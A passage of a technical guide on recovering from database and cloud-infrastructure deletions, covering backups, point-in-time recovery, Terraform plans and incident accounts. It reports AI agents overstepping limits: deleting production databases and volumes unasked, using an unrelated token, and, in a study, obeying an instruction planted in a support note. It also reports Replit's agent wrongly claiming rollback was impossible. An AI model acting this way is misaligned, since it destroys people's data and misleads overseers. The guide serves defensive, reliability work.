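SET price_cents = s.old_price
FROM rise_oct_saved s
WHERE p.id = s.id AND p.price_cents = s.new_price;
```

| Product | Before | After the rise | Later edit | After the reverse update |
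|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | €20.00 | €22.00 | None | €20.00 |
| Pan | €30.00 | €33.00 | A colleague sets €29.00 for a sale | €29.00 |
| Knife | €15.00 | €16.50 | A supplier import adds 4%, giving €17.16 | €17.16 |

Without the last condition, the update would set the pan back to €30.00 and end the sale. The knife's price was also changed later, but the import calculated it from the raised price, so someone has to correct it by hand to €15.60. A query for products whose price still differs from `old_price` lists both the pan and the knife.

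The command changes only the price, so it keeps any description that someone rewrote during the week. It is safe to repeat, unlike a script that divides by 1.1. But it also reverts a price of €22.00 that a colleague checked and decided to keep. For columns that may contain NULL, the comparison should use `IS NOT DISTINCT FROM`, because in SQL `NULL = NULL` is not true.

Waghmare and Sufi also tried a reverse update of this kind in the SQLite tests where dropping a new table lost a later row. The agent tool they used committed every update before it returned, so there was no open transaction for a later `ROLLBACK` to undo, and the reversal depended on the old value that their test program had saved. The reversal restored that value in all four trials where the row itself had not changed since the update, and kept the newer value in the two trials where the row had changed.

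Each scenario ran on two small test databases, one with plain English characters and one with a wider character set, and a complete repeat gave the same results. These tests show that the method does what its SQL implies, but they are far too limited to estimate how often it would fail in a busy shop. They also did not cover simultaneous writes. Putting the check and the write into one statement helps with those, because PostgreSQL checks the condition again if another transaction has just changed the row. A script that reads the prices and then writes them back can overwrite an edit made in between.

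Reloading the whole product table instead would erase the pan's sale price, just as restoring a whole file erased a colleague's edit. In the 300 trials of *EvoUndo* (2026), restoring a full snapshot never both undid a change to the software around an agent and kept a valid later one.

### Triggers, messages and exports

Changing 12,000 prices may start other programs. A database trigger may add a row to a price history for each product, the search page may receive 12,000 messages with the new prices, and a nightly export may send the new prices to a comparison site. Reversing the update doesn't remove the history rows and can't recall the export.

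Reversing the update is itself an update, so it sets off the same programs again. Cancelling the rise lowers 12,000 prices at once, and if the shop emails customers when an item on their wish list gets cheaper, it could send thousands of emails about discounts that don't exist. Before the first batch, the team should list the table's triggers and the programs that read its changes, and decide for each whether to pause it, let it run or send a correction. Switching off all triggers would stop the emails but also leave a gap in the price history, which the shop may need when a customer disputes what a kettle cost that week.

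## Restoring a database from backup and counting the loss

The shop could cancel its price rise because it had saved the old prices. If nobody saved the old values, the team has to take them from a backup, which may be hours old. Planners set upper limits on how much recent data a restore may lose, called the recovery point objective, and on how long it may take, called the recovery time objective.

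### Replaying a log up to a chosen moment

A full backup is a copy of everything in the database at one moment. PostgreSQL can make one with `pg_dump`, which writes the commands needed to rebuild the tables, or with `pg_basebackup`, which copies the database's files. A dump made at 02:00 can restore only the data that existed at 02:00.

Point-in-time recovery can also restore the data as it was at 09:59, because it combines a copy of the database files, called a base backup, with a log of every later change. PostgreSQL always keeps this log, in 16 MB files, to recover from crashes, but it reuses old files when it no longer needs them. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* explains how to turn on archiving, which copies each full log file to other storage before PostgreSQL reuses it. Archiving is off by default, so a team that runs its own server and never changed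 this setting has only its full backups.

Suppose the shop's last base backup finished at 02:00. To get the database as it stood at 09:59, somebody does the following:

1. Copy the base backup to an empty server.
2. Tell this server where the archived log files are and when to stop.
3. Create an empty file called `recovery.signal` and start the server, which repeats every logged change since the backup and stops at 09:59.
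4. Check the data before letting anyone use it.

The second step takes two lines in the server's settings:

```
restore_command = 'cp "/backup/log/%f" "%p"'
recovery_target_time = '2026-10-20 09:59:00+00'
```

The `+00` is the time zone. Without it, the server uses its own zone and may stop recovery an hour or more from the intended moment. Archiving should be off on the new server, at least until somebody has checked the archive destination, because settings copied from the live server may send log files to the same place.

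The replay runs only forward. If the team stops it too early, they can set a later time and continue. If it has already passed the mistake, they must start again from the base backup, so the first guess should be early. The stopping point must fall after the base backup ended. A backup that ran from 01:20 to 02:00 can't restore the database to its state at 01:40, so the team would have to start from the previous backup.

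A team that knows a risky migration is coming can avoid guessing by naming the moment just before it:

```sql
SELECT pg_create_restore_point('before_phone_drop');
```

The restore can then stop at that name instead of at a time. An agent can run this line as the first step of a migration if its database account has permission.

Other databases need different preparation, which Kaya and colleagues list in their study of agent mistakes. By default, MySQL keeps the binary log needed for replay, but MariaDB keeps one only if somebody switches it on. SQLite has no log that a team could replay onto an old copy, so a restore loses everything written since the copy was made. MongoDB can replay a saved log up to a chosen time, but according to its documentation, setting this limit by hand might corrupt data.

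A second live server protects the shop from a broken disk, but it doesn't replace backups. *Backup and Recovery Strategy*, a draft guide for the Cassandra database, points out that replication copies accidental deletions to every replica almost immediately. Likewise, a PostgreSQL standby that replays the log continuously will drop a column moments after the main server does.

### The two figures for the shop

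If the shop's database writes 2 GB of log an hour, it fills a 16 MB log file about every 29 seconds. If the server's disk fails, the shop loses the last, unarchived file, which holds two or three orders. At night the file fills more slowly, so its transactions stay at risk for longer. The setting `archive_timeout` forces the server to start a new file after a given time, and about a minute is reasonable according to the documentation. Much shorter limits waste storage, because a forced file takes up the full 16 MB even if it is nearly empty.

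This figure is valid only while archiving works. If the copy command starts failing at midnight, customers notice nothing, because the server keeps the files and tries again. But by 10:00, ten hours of changes exist only on the server's disk. If that disk fills up, the database shuts down. Operators should set an alert for the age of the newest archived file.

The restore time depends on the size of the database and the age of the last base backup. If the new server can copy 200 MB a second, copying the 200 GB database takes about 17 minutes. Replaying the 16 GB of log written since 02:00 takes about another five minutes at 50 MB a second, for a total of about 22 minutes.

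With weekly base backups, the same restore could be much slower. Just before the next backup, the server would have to replay nearly seven days of log, about 330 GB, which takes almost two hours. PostgreSQL 17 and later can also make incremental backups, which contain mostly the data that has changed since an earlier backup. Making these every night keeps the replay short without repeated full copies. But restoring one also requires every earlier backup it depends on, so a cleanup script that deletes old backups could make the newest one unusable.

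These speeds are assumptions, and a team can find its own only by timing a test restore onto a spare server. The test also reveals missing log files and expired passwords. PostgreSQL's log doesn't include the server's configuration files, so the team has to back those up separately.

### A migration at 10:00, noticed at 10:45

At 10:00 an agent's migration drops the `phone` column from the customer table. At 10:45 a courier company complains that the shop's parcel labels have no phone numbers. The shop has taken five orders a minute throughout.

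The simplest plan is to close the shop and return the whole database to 09:59. This recovers all the phone numbers but discards 46 minutes of work, including about 230 orders and 30 new customer accounts. The shop would be closed for 30 minutes (22 for the restore and eight for checks), during which customers would normally place another 150 orders. If the team kept the shop open during the restore and switched databases at 11:15, it would discard 380 orders instead of 230.

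The 230 customers have already paid, received a confirmation and perhaps had a parcel packed. PostgreSQL's instructions are to copy the damaged database before overwriting it, if there is space. Here that copy is essential because it holds the 230 orders, which a script can put back. The restored database will continue numbering orders from roughly where it stood at 09:59, so new customers will get numbers that already appear in other people's emails. Before reopening, the team should move the counter past the highest order number in the saved copy.

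The better plan leaves the live database running. The team restores the backup to a second server, stops at 09:59 and takes only the phone numbers from it:

```sql
-- On the second server
\copy (SELECT id, phone FROM customers) TO 'phones.csv' CSV

-- On the live database
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN phone text;
CREATE TABLE phone_restored (id integer PRIMARY KEY, phone text);
\copy phone_restored FROM 'phones.csv' CSV

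UPDATE customers c
SET phone = r.phone
FROM phone_restored r
WHERE c.id = r.id AND c.phone IS NULL
  AND c.id BETWEEN 1 AND 5000;
```

The last command covers the first 5,000 customers, and 399 more batches cover the rest. At the pace of the name backfill, that takes 13 minutes. The team can add the empty column without waiting for the second server, and redeploy the old code. Customers can then re-enter their numbers, and the condition `c.phone IS NULL` stops the script from overwriting the new ones.

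| Plan | Orders discarded | Shop closed | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore last night's dump | 2,625 | Yes | As at 02:00 |
| Restore everything to 09:59 | 230 | About 30 minutes | As at 09:59 |
| Restore to a second server and copy the column | None | No | As at 09:59, back after about 45 minutes |

Copying the column still loses a little data. A number that a customer changed between 09:59 and 10:00 reverts to the old one, unless the team had set a named restore point just before the migration. Customers who registered after 10:00 could not give a number. The change was therefore recoverable with loss, but the loss is small enough for the shop to repair by email.

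### When copying back one column fails

The plan worked because only one column was damaged, every row still had its old id, and nothing written after 10:00 depended on the missing numbers.

If the migration had instead overwritten the product prices, the team could still copy the old prices back, but 230 orders would already contain the wrong ones. Those customers would have paid too much or too little, and neither plan would change that. Restoring everything to 09:59 would even hide the problem, because the orders would disappear from the database while the charges stayed on customers' cards.

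Copying also needs a reliable way to match old rows with current ones. If the migration renumbered the customers, id 900 may belong to Ben on the second server and to Chloe in the live database. Matching by email address might work, but two accounts can share an address and customers can change theirs. A wrong match gives one customer another's phone number, which is worse than an empty field.

A wiped table is particularly hard to restore once it is back in use. After Wisp's agent emptied the company's production database, returning customers received new accounts. An old account restored from a backup then conflicts with the new one, which has the same email address, and any work the customer did in the meantime belongs to the new account. Somebody has to merge the two, customer by customer or with a carefully tested script.

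If the damage covers twenty related tables, it may be quicker and easier to restore the whole database and put the 230 later orders back from the saved copy. To restore only the damaged tables, the team would have to copy each one in the right order and check that every order still points to an existing customer. The choice depends on whether the damaged data or the data that arrived afterwards is smaller and easier to move.

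A team can't restore a database from a backup that has expired. If it keeps base backups and logs for seven days, it can't recover a column whose loss it notices on the eighth day. An agent or a cloud account may also have deleted the backups together with the server.

### Undo commands built into the database

Some databases keep deleted data for a while, so a team may not need a backup to recover it. In most of these databases, the protection covers only certain commands.

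Cassandra, a database that spreads its data over many servers, by default takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, according to the Apache Cassandra documentation. A snapshot uses hard links, which are second names for existing files, so making one copies no data. Dropping the table removes the original names, but the files remain under the second names. The snapshot also includes the command that recreates the table.

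An administrator then has to recreate the table and load the files back on every server that held part of it. AxonOps' *Cassandra Backup Procedures* warns that the recreated table gets a new directory while the snapshot stays in the old one. Someone who looks only in the new directory will find nothing and may conclude that the data is gone. The snapshots are on the same disks as the tables, so losing the disks means losing both. They also don't help after an ordinary `UPDATE` or `DELETE`, which triggers no snapshot.

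ClickHouse restores a dropped table with `UNDROP TABLE`. By default, according to ClickHouse, the command works for eight minutes after the drop in the usual type of database on a team's own servers, and for eight hours in shared databases in its cloud service. If an agent drops a table at 10:00 and somebody notices at 10:45, the command can still restore it in the cloud but not on the team's own servers. Adding `SYNC` to the drop command removes the table without this delay, so `UNDROP` can't bring it back. Reviewers should look for `SYNC` in an agent's scripts, since it looks like a harmless performance option. `UNDROP` also doesn't reverse `TRUNCATE`, which empties a table, or the commands that delete and change rows.

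Snowflake is a cloud data warehouse, a database where companies analyse data copied from other systems. It keeps earlier versions of changed and deleted data through a feature called Time Travel. According to Snowflake's *Understanding & using Time Travel*, a user can query a table as it was five minutes ago, clone it as it was yesterday or restore it with `UNDROP` after dropping it. The default period is one day. Enterprise edition customers can extend it to 90 days, and any customer can set it to zero, which turns Time Travel off.

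If somebody shortens a table's retention period from ten days to one, Snowflake moves the older history out of the customer's reach. An agent asked to cut storage costs could do this with a single command, and nothing would appear to be missing until someone needed the history. An administrator can prevent this by setting a minimum retention period for the whole account.

A dropped column is harder to get back than a dropped table. According to Snowflake's *AT* reference page, queries of past data use the table's current columns. A query for 09:59 therefore runs without error and returns every customer, but without the phone column that the agent dropped at 10:00. A clone of the table as it stood at 09:59 may still include the column, but a team should test this on a small table before relying on it. If the user asks for the data "before" a particular statement, Snowflake returns the data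 from just before that statement finished, including changes that other users committed while the statement ran.

BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, has a time travel window that customers can set to between two and seven days. It then keeps deleted data for another seven days as a fail-safe. After that, according to Google Cloud's *Restore deleted tables*, not even Google's support staff can restore a deleted table.

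| Database | What it can bring back | How long, by default |
|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | Dropped or emptied tables | Until somebody deletes the snapshot or the disk is lost |
| ClickHouse, own servers | Dropped tables | 8 minutes |
| ClickHouse Cloud, shared databases | Dropped tables | 8 hours |
| Snowflake | Dropped tables, changed and deleted rows | 1 day |
| BigQuery | Deleted tables | 2 to 7 days, depending on the setting, then 7 more as a fail-safe |

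The shop stores its orders in PostgreSQL, which has no comparable way to undo a committed change. But if the shop copies its customer table to a data warehouse every night, the warehouse also has the phone numbers as they were a few hours ago. Fetching them from there may be faster than restoring 200 GB.

### Twenty-two scripted mistakes, with and without a backup

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu measured how much these differences matter. The opening section gave some of their results, but how far a team can rely on them depends on the study's design.

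For the scripted half of the study, the researchers wrote 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table, deleting rows without a condition, or running a staging cleanup on production, and ran them on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. Every fiftieth row of the production data was a protected row. A mistake counted as permanent loss if a protected row was still missing or altered after the researchers tried the database's own recovery methods.

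One of the 22 mistakes, a deletion that takes effect later, did not apply to these four databases. Without a backup, 17 of the other 21 caused permanent loss on PostgreSQL, and the results were about as bad on the other three databases. Four of the 21 did not apply to SQLite, three of them because SQLite has no user accounts.

Of the four harmless mistakes on PostgreSQL, two changed only user accounts and permissions, and the other two were a deletion and a drop that the script rolled back instead of committing. Every committed deletion, overwrite or drop of protected data was permanent. The four databases differed on only one mistake, a drop inside an open transaction, which MySQL and MariaDB commit immediately.

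No protected rows were permanently lost with each vendor's minimum backup. The minimum was a base backup with archived logs for PostgreSQL, a dump with the binary log for MySQL and MariaDB, and a copy of the database file for SQLite. Kaya and colleagues treat this as a check that the documented instructions work, not as an estimate of success in practice, because no orders arrived between the backup and the mistakes.

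The scripts also ran the mistakes under a restricted account that could not change the schema, and separately behind a filter that rejected dangerous commands. On PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB, the restricted account blocked 62% of the mistakes. The filter caught some that the account allowed, such as an update of every row, but the researchers had written its rules in the same week as the mistakes. Neither the account nor the filter stopped the staging cleanup that ran on production, because it consisted of ordinary deletions, and only a backup helped with it.

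### Small models on nine databases

The second half tested live agents on nine databases, with no backup prepared. The six models were small enough to run on a laptop and open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. In one task, the agent was told "Disk usage on the database is at 95%" and asked to reduce it immediately. The main results come from four of the models, with 432 trials for each combination of database and account type.

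| Database | Protected rows lost, default account | Original rows lost, default account | Original rows lost, restricted account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
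| SQLite | 15.5% | about 6% | Has no accounts |

The first two columns of figures differ because only the first counts the loss of a backup copy of the orders table. That copy was the only thing lost in 215 of the 392 trials with loss under the default account. In 61 of those 215, the agent's task was to free disk space, and the copy was the easiest thing to delete. The originals survived, but a team that relied on the copy would have lost its backup without noticing.

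Cassandra's zero came from its automatic snapshots. Agents destroyed protected rows in 62 of 432 trials (14%), and the snapshots restored all of them. On ClickHouse, `UNDROP` restored the dropped tables, which reduced the rate from 16% to 3.9%. In both cases the researchers ran the recovery seconds after the mistake. A person who took 45 minutes to notice would have had the same result on Cassandra and a much worse one on ClickHouse.

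The restricted account prevented all loss of original rows on Valkey and Kafka, because it blocked the commands that had caused nearly all of it. On PostgreSQL it made no difference, and 21 trials lost original rows under each account. It blocked `DROP` and `TRUNCATE`, but it had to allow updates and deletes, which applications need and which can also destroy data. In 11 of the 21 default-account trials, the agent had obeyed an instruction, planted in a customer-support note, to delete all cancelled orders. In six of 36 paired PostgreSQL trials of the disk-space task, an agent that wasn't allowed to empty or drop a table deleted rows from it instead. Some agents also used access that their task had not given them.

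Agents damaged databases they could barely use. On Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, the models completed only 8% to 26% of ordinary tasks, such as reading a few records. Yet Valkey had the highest loss of original rows, because a model can empty it with a one-word command without knowing what it contains.

### How far the percentages carry

These percentages don't predict how often a commercial agent will lose data, because the tests didn't include the much stronger models behind products such as Claude Code. The largest model tested had 35 billion parameters, of which about three billion were active at a time. Size made no clear difference within the tested range. The loss rate was 12.0% for the smallest model and 12.7% for the largest, but each ran with only one random seed. Across the four main models, the rate varied from 3.0% to 16.8%, about as widely as across the nine databases.

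The 432 trials per database also amount to far fewer than 432 independent observations. They come from 12 tasks in three wordings, repeated with four models and three random seeds, and the outcome was the same across seeds at least 94% of the time. Treating every trial as independent gives MySQL a range of 12% to 19%. When Kaya and colleagues allowed for the repetition, the range widened to 7% to 25%. The differences between the restricted and default accounts for original rows also fail their strictest test.

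Some of the most useful figures come from analyses the researchers added after registering their design and seven hypotheses. They added the separate count of original rows after seeing the results, and Cassandra's zero depends on a recovery test they added after the first tables. They mark such analyses clearly, and the count of original rows makes the losses look smaller, so there is little reason to suspect that they chose it to alarm readers. Still, other researchers should repeat both analyses before anyone chooses a database based on them.

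The researchers used their own test software and disclose that they develop a database tool, LibreDB Studio. Two of their choices, the Valkey layout and the emptied MySQL log, probably raised the losses on those databases. No independent person checked the automatic scoring. All the databases ran on single servers with little data, so the study can't show what replicas or a cloud provider's own backups would have saved.

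The mechanisms are more reliable than the percentages because they follow from documented behaviour that a reader can test in minutes. Without a backup, a committed `DELETE` on PostgreSQL is permanent, whichever model sends it. The study supports testing a restore before switching to a better model or restricting the account, because only the backup saved the protected rows from every mistake in the scripted tests. On MySQL and MariaDB, however, restoring the backup left the unwanted administrator account in place.

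### The rollback that Replit's agent called impossible

Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database during his change freeze in July 2025. Fortune, citing his posts, reported that the deleted records covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had destroyed months of work in seconds.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Accounts differ on how he got the data back. Kaya and colleagues, citing posts by Lemkin and by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, write that the platform's rollback restored the data. Fortune wrote that Lemkin recovered it "manually". Both may be true if he started the rollback himself.

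Lemkin told the magazine that in hindsight he would not have relied on the agent's word: "I would have challenged that and found out … it was wrong". Masad called the deletion "Unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases, improve its rollback system and add a planning-only mode for the agent. Neither man is quoted there saying how much recent work was lost in the restore. The loss was probably small because of the freeze, but for a shop that takes five orders a minute it would have been the main question.

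The agent's mistake about the rollback could have done more damage than the deletion. Someone who believes the data is gone may start rebuilding it by hand, reuse the damaged database or let the last good backup expire. When the courier company calls at 10:45, the shop should first find out which backups and undo commands exist, starting with whichever expires soonest, and suspend any job that deletes old backups.

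## Limiting and reversing the deletion of cloud infrastructure

An agent that deletes the cloud service running a database may also delete the backups. Terraform can remove the network, servers and database in one command. How much the team can recover depends on the settings it chose beforehand and on how long the provider keeps what customers delete.

### How Terraform decides what to create and delete

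Terraform keeps a state file that lists the resources it manages and the provider's id for each. Before a change, it reads the current settings of every listed resource from the provider and compares them with the configuration files that describe the infrastructure. It doesn't search the account for other resources.

| In the files | In the state file | In the cloud account | What Terraform plans |
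|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes, same settings | Nothing |
| Yes | Yes | Yes, other settings | Change it in place, or delete it and create it again |
| Yes | Yes | No | Create it |
| Yes | No | Yes | Create a duplicate, which fails if the name is in use |
| No | Yes | Yes | Destroy it |
| No | No | Yes | Nothing |

If the state file is missing, Terraform plans to create everything again, even though all of it is still running. If somebody removes a database from the configuration files, Terraform plans to delete the real database.

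Changing a resource's label in the files can also cause its deletion. If an agent tidying the files changes the database's label from `shop` to `main`, Terraform plans to delete the database and create an empty one, because `shop` is gone from the files and `main` is new. A `moved` block, which records the old and new labels, prevents this.

The command `terraform plan` prints the intended changes without making them. In a sample plan from KodeKloud, a training company, `+` marks a resource to create, `~` one to change in place and `-` one to destroy. `-/+` means destroy and then create a replacement. Terraform replaces a resource when the provider's API has no way to change the setting on the existing one, according to the *lifecycle reference* from HashiCorp, which makes Terraform.

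### A one-word edit that replaces a database

Suppose the shop's database runs on Amazon RDS, AWS's managed database service, and its disk is unencrypted. A manager asks an agent to turn encryption on, and the agent changes one word in the files, from `false` to `true`. The plan looks like this:

```
  # aws_db_instance.shop must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "shop" {
      ~ endpoint          = "shop.abc123.rds..." -> (known after apply)
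      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
        # (48 unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

AWS can't encrypt the disk of an existing RDS database, so if someone turned on encryption in the Terraform files, Terraform would delete the database with 2,000,000 customers and create an empty, encrypted one. The next plan would report no differences, because the files and the account would match. To encrypt the data without losing it, somebody has to copy a snapshot with encryption switched on and create a new database from the copy.

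Anyone who reads only the edited file sees a sensible security improvement. The loss shows in the plan, in the words "must be replaced" and in the count of resources to destroy. The count alone is a weak signal, because a plan that also replaces ten servers ends with "11 to destroy" and looks like routine maintenance. These commands save the plan and print the name of every resource it would delete or replace:

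```
terraform plan -out tfplan
terraform show -json tfplan | jq -r '.resource_changes[]
  | select(.change.actions | any(. == "delete")) | .address'
```

According to HashiCorp, applying a saved plan also ensures that Terraform makes only the expected changes. Without a saved plan, `terraform apply` makes a new one and prompts for approval, and the `-auto-approve` option skips that prompt. An agent that shows a person a plan and then runs `terraform apply -auto-approve` may therefore carry out a plan the person never saw.

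Terraform's `create_before_destroy` setting creates the replacement before the old resource is destroyed. HashiCorp leaves it off by default because many resources, including RDS databases, need a unique name. The setting would shorten an outage when replacing a server, but a replacement database would still be empty.

### What the files can and cannot rebuild

| Resource | What Terraform brings back | What stays lost without a backup |
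|---|---|---|
| Networks, firewall rules, load balancers | All of it | Perhaps a public address that partners have entered in their own systems |
| Servers | All of them, once the team deploys the program | Files saved only on a server's own disk |
| Database | An empty database with the same settings | Every row |
| Storage volume (a virtual disk) | An empty disk | Every file |
| Bucket (online storage for files) | An empty bucket | Product photos, invoices and anything else in it |
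| Encryption key | A different key | Everything encrypted with the old key |

Encryption keys are the easiest resource to misjudge because they look like configuration and cost almost nothing. Deleting one makes every database, disk and backup encrypted with it unreadable, including copies stored elsewhere.

A reviewer can usually approve a plan that replaces resources in the top two rows if the organization can tolerate the interruption. For resources in the other rows, someone has to know where the contents will come from before the command runs.

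### Why the DataTalks.Club database disappeared

DataTalks.Club offers free online courses in data and machine learning. On 26 February 2026 its founder, Alexey Grigorev, lost the course platform's database, which held two and a half years of homework and projects. He described the loss about a week later, writing as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and again in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

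Grigorev wanted to host a second website on AWS. He told Claude Code to add it to the Terraform project that already ran the course platform, because sharing a network would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent advised keeping the projects separate, but he overruled it.

He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old machine, not in shared online storage as he believed. Without it, Terraform planned to create the whole platform again. In the interview, he remembered that the plan had about a hundred resources when he expected five or six. The agent was running without permission prompts and started applying the plan while he was still puzzling over the number. He stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates.

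Grigorev asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those, using AWS's command-line tool. Meanwhile, he archived the Terraform folder on the old computer, including the real state file, and pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, and Grigorev didn't notice that the old state file had replaced the new one.

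Until that moment, `terraform destroy` would have deleted only the duplicates, because the state file listed nothing else, but from then on it applied to production. The agent proposed using the command to finish the cleanup, arguing that Terraform had created the resources and should remove them. Grigorev found this reasonable and let it run. The command deleted the database, network, servers and load balancers. If he had read a destroy plan first, he would have seen the production database listed.

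Grigorev was calm at first, because he relied on the automated snapshots that RDS made every night at two. The event list still showed the latest one, but the snapshot itself was gone. According to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*, deleting an instance (a running database server) also deletes its automated backups, which "can't be recovered", while snapshots that a user made by hand remain.

Around midnight he paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to his bill. Support answered within 40 minutes and found a copy of the snapshot that he could not see in his account. He rebuilt the network and servers with Terraform while he waited, and that went fairly quickly. About 24 hours after the deletion, the snapshot appeared in his account, and he created a new database from it. Its course answers table held 1,943,200 rows.

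Grigorev writes that AWS restored everything, but he doesn't give a row count from before the deletion or the time of the snapshot. If the snapshot was the one from 2 a.m. that day, the answers students submitted in the next 21 hours would be missing.

AWS advises customers who delete an instance by mistake to contact its support team immediately, because recovery "might be possible for up to six days". So customers can't recover the automated backups themselves, but AWS sometimes still can. That is too uncertain to plan on. Even if it worked for the shop, 24 hours without a database would mean losing about 7,200 orders.

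The two accounts differ slightly. In the post, the agent announced the destroy command because it could not otherwise finish the deletions, while in the interview it found deleting things one by one boring. The post was written closer to the event, so its wording is probably more accurate. Both accounts give the same order of events, including the swapped state file, and in both Grigorev blames himself.

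Afterwards, he moved the state file to S3, AWS's bucket storage, and turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. He gave the second website its own Terraform project, as the agent had first suggested, but kept everything in one AWS account because he works alone. A nightly job exports the data to files that neither Terraform nor the database service controls.

He also built a restore test. At three each morning, a script creates a new database from that night's backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, runs a count on one table, and then stops the database so that he pays only for its storage. The count shows that the backup opens, but it would not reveal a missing column.

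He wrote in the post that agents no longer run Terraform commands, and that he reads every plan and types the commands himself.

### Two Railway volumes deleted by the same call

On Railway, a hosting company, PostgreSQL stores its data on a volume. On 13 April 2026, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgres volume lost* finding two volumes attached to one database service and deleting the wrong one through Railway's API. A Railway employee replied that the API call deletes a volume immediately and permanently. Customers had 48 hours to cancel a deletion only if they had made it in the dashboard, Railway's web page for managing projects. The employee offered no way to recover the data.

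Eleven days later the same call deleted a volume at PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a coding agent in the editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume. It searched for an API token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token for adding and removing domain names, but it also allowed volume deletions. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held production data, and its backups became unavailable too.

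Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published his account more than 30 hours later, when Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from PocketOS's customers, which had no record of the bookings, so Crane's team reconstructed what it could from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

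Railway recovered the data. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Crane announced this on 27 April and describes the restoration as apparently complete. PocketOS presumably still had to combine the recovered bookings with those its customers had entered since Saturday.

Railway gave its version in a post by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two sides agree on what the agent did and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. They disagree about the rest:

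| Point | Crane | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Every Railway token has full power | Narrower tokens existed, but the token page did not make the choice clear |
| The backups | Railway stored them in the same volume, so they went with it | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters |
| The API call | An ordinary request could wipe production without confirmation | The agent used a legacy endpoint that lacked the dashboard's delay |

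The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists limit access to a workspace, a project or an environment, but not to one kind of operation. PocketOS therefore could not have made a token only for domain names, but a token limited to staging would have kept the agent away from the production volume.

Railway's guides support Crane's claim about the backups. *Back Up and Restore Postgres* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, and that only database dumps stored elsewhere survive the deletion of a volume or project. The word "legacy" is also doubtful, because in April Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* listed the deletion among its ordinary examples, with a warning that it was permanent.

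Crane's account has weaknesses too. He wrote it during the outage, and he quotes a public reply from Railway's chief executive, then complains that the man had not responded in public. He also treats the agent's written "confession" as proof of what went wrong. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That may be true, but a model's later explanation is newly generated text, not a record of how it reached the decision.

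Nobody has explained why the same call permanently deleted one customer's data but could be reversed for the other. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps disaster copies whether or not a customer sets up backups, so a copy of the volume deleted on 13 April may also have existed. Crane's post drew wide attention and the other customer's question did not, but neither company has linked this to the outcome. Neither team could undo the deletion on its own, and PocketOS got its data back only because Railway recovered it.

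### What a 48-hour window does and doesn't cover

On 1 May, Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced that volume deletions through the API now take effect after 48 hours, as in the dashboard. This is a soft delete, in which the provider marks the volume as deleted and removes it later. Railway also delays deleting the backups and emails the customer a link to cancel the deletion.

Somebody has to read that email in time. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday afternoon, before most offices reopen.

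The window can also confuse whoever made the deletion. In August, meirelon complained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that Railway reported success but kept listing the volume. After trying five ways to delete it, meirelon learned that it was already queued for deletion. The volume had no service attached, so the dashboard did not show it, and the emailed link was the obvious way to cancel. An agent in the same position might conclude that the deletion had failed and try a stronger command.

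Soft delete doesn't apply to commands run inside the database. *Volume data loss* describes a customer who found empty tables in September. The volume was attached and healthy, so there was no deletion to cancel, and the customer had no backups.

Other providers have different windows, or none:

| Deleted resource | How long it can come back | Who can bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| RDS database | Perhaps six days | AWS support staff |
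| Railway volume | 48 hours | The customer |
| Volume on a NetApp storage system | At least 12 hours by default | An administrator |
| Akamai volume | Not at all, according to Akamai's *Delete a volume* | Nobody |

In April, Railway's rule depended on whether someone used the dashboard or the API, so a team should check its provider's rule for each way of deleting a resource.

### The disputed AWS outage

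An AWS outage in December 2025 may be an example of such a deletion. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that an AWS system was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Other employees told the newspaper that this was the second such disruption in recent months.

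In a rebuttal, Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls". It said the interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It called the report of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event had happened elsewhere in the company.

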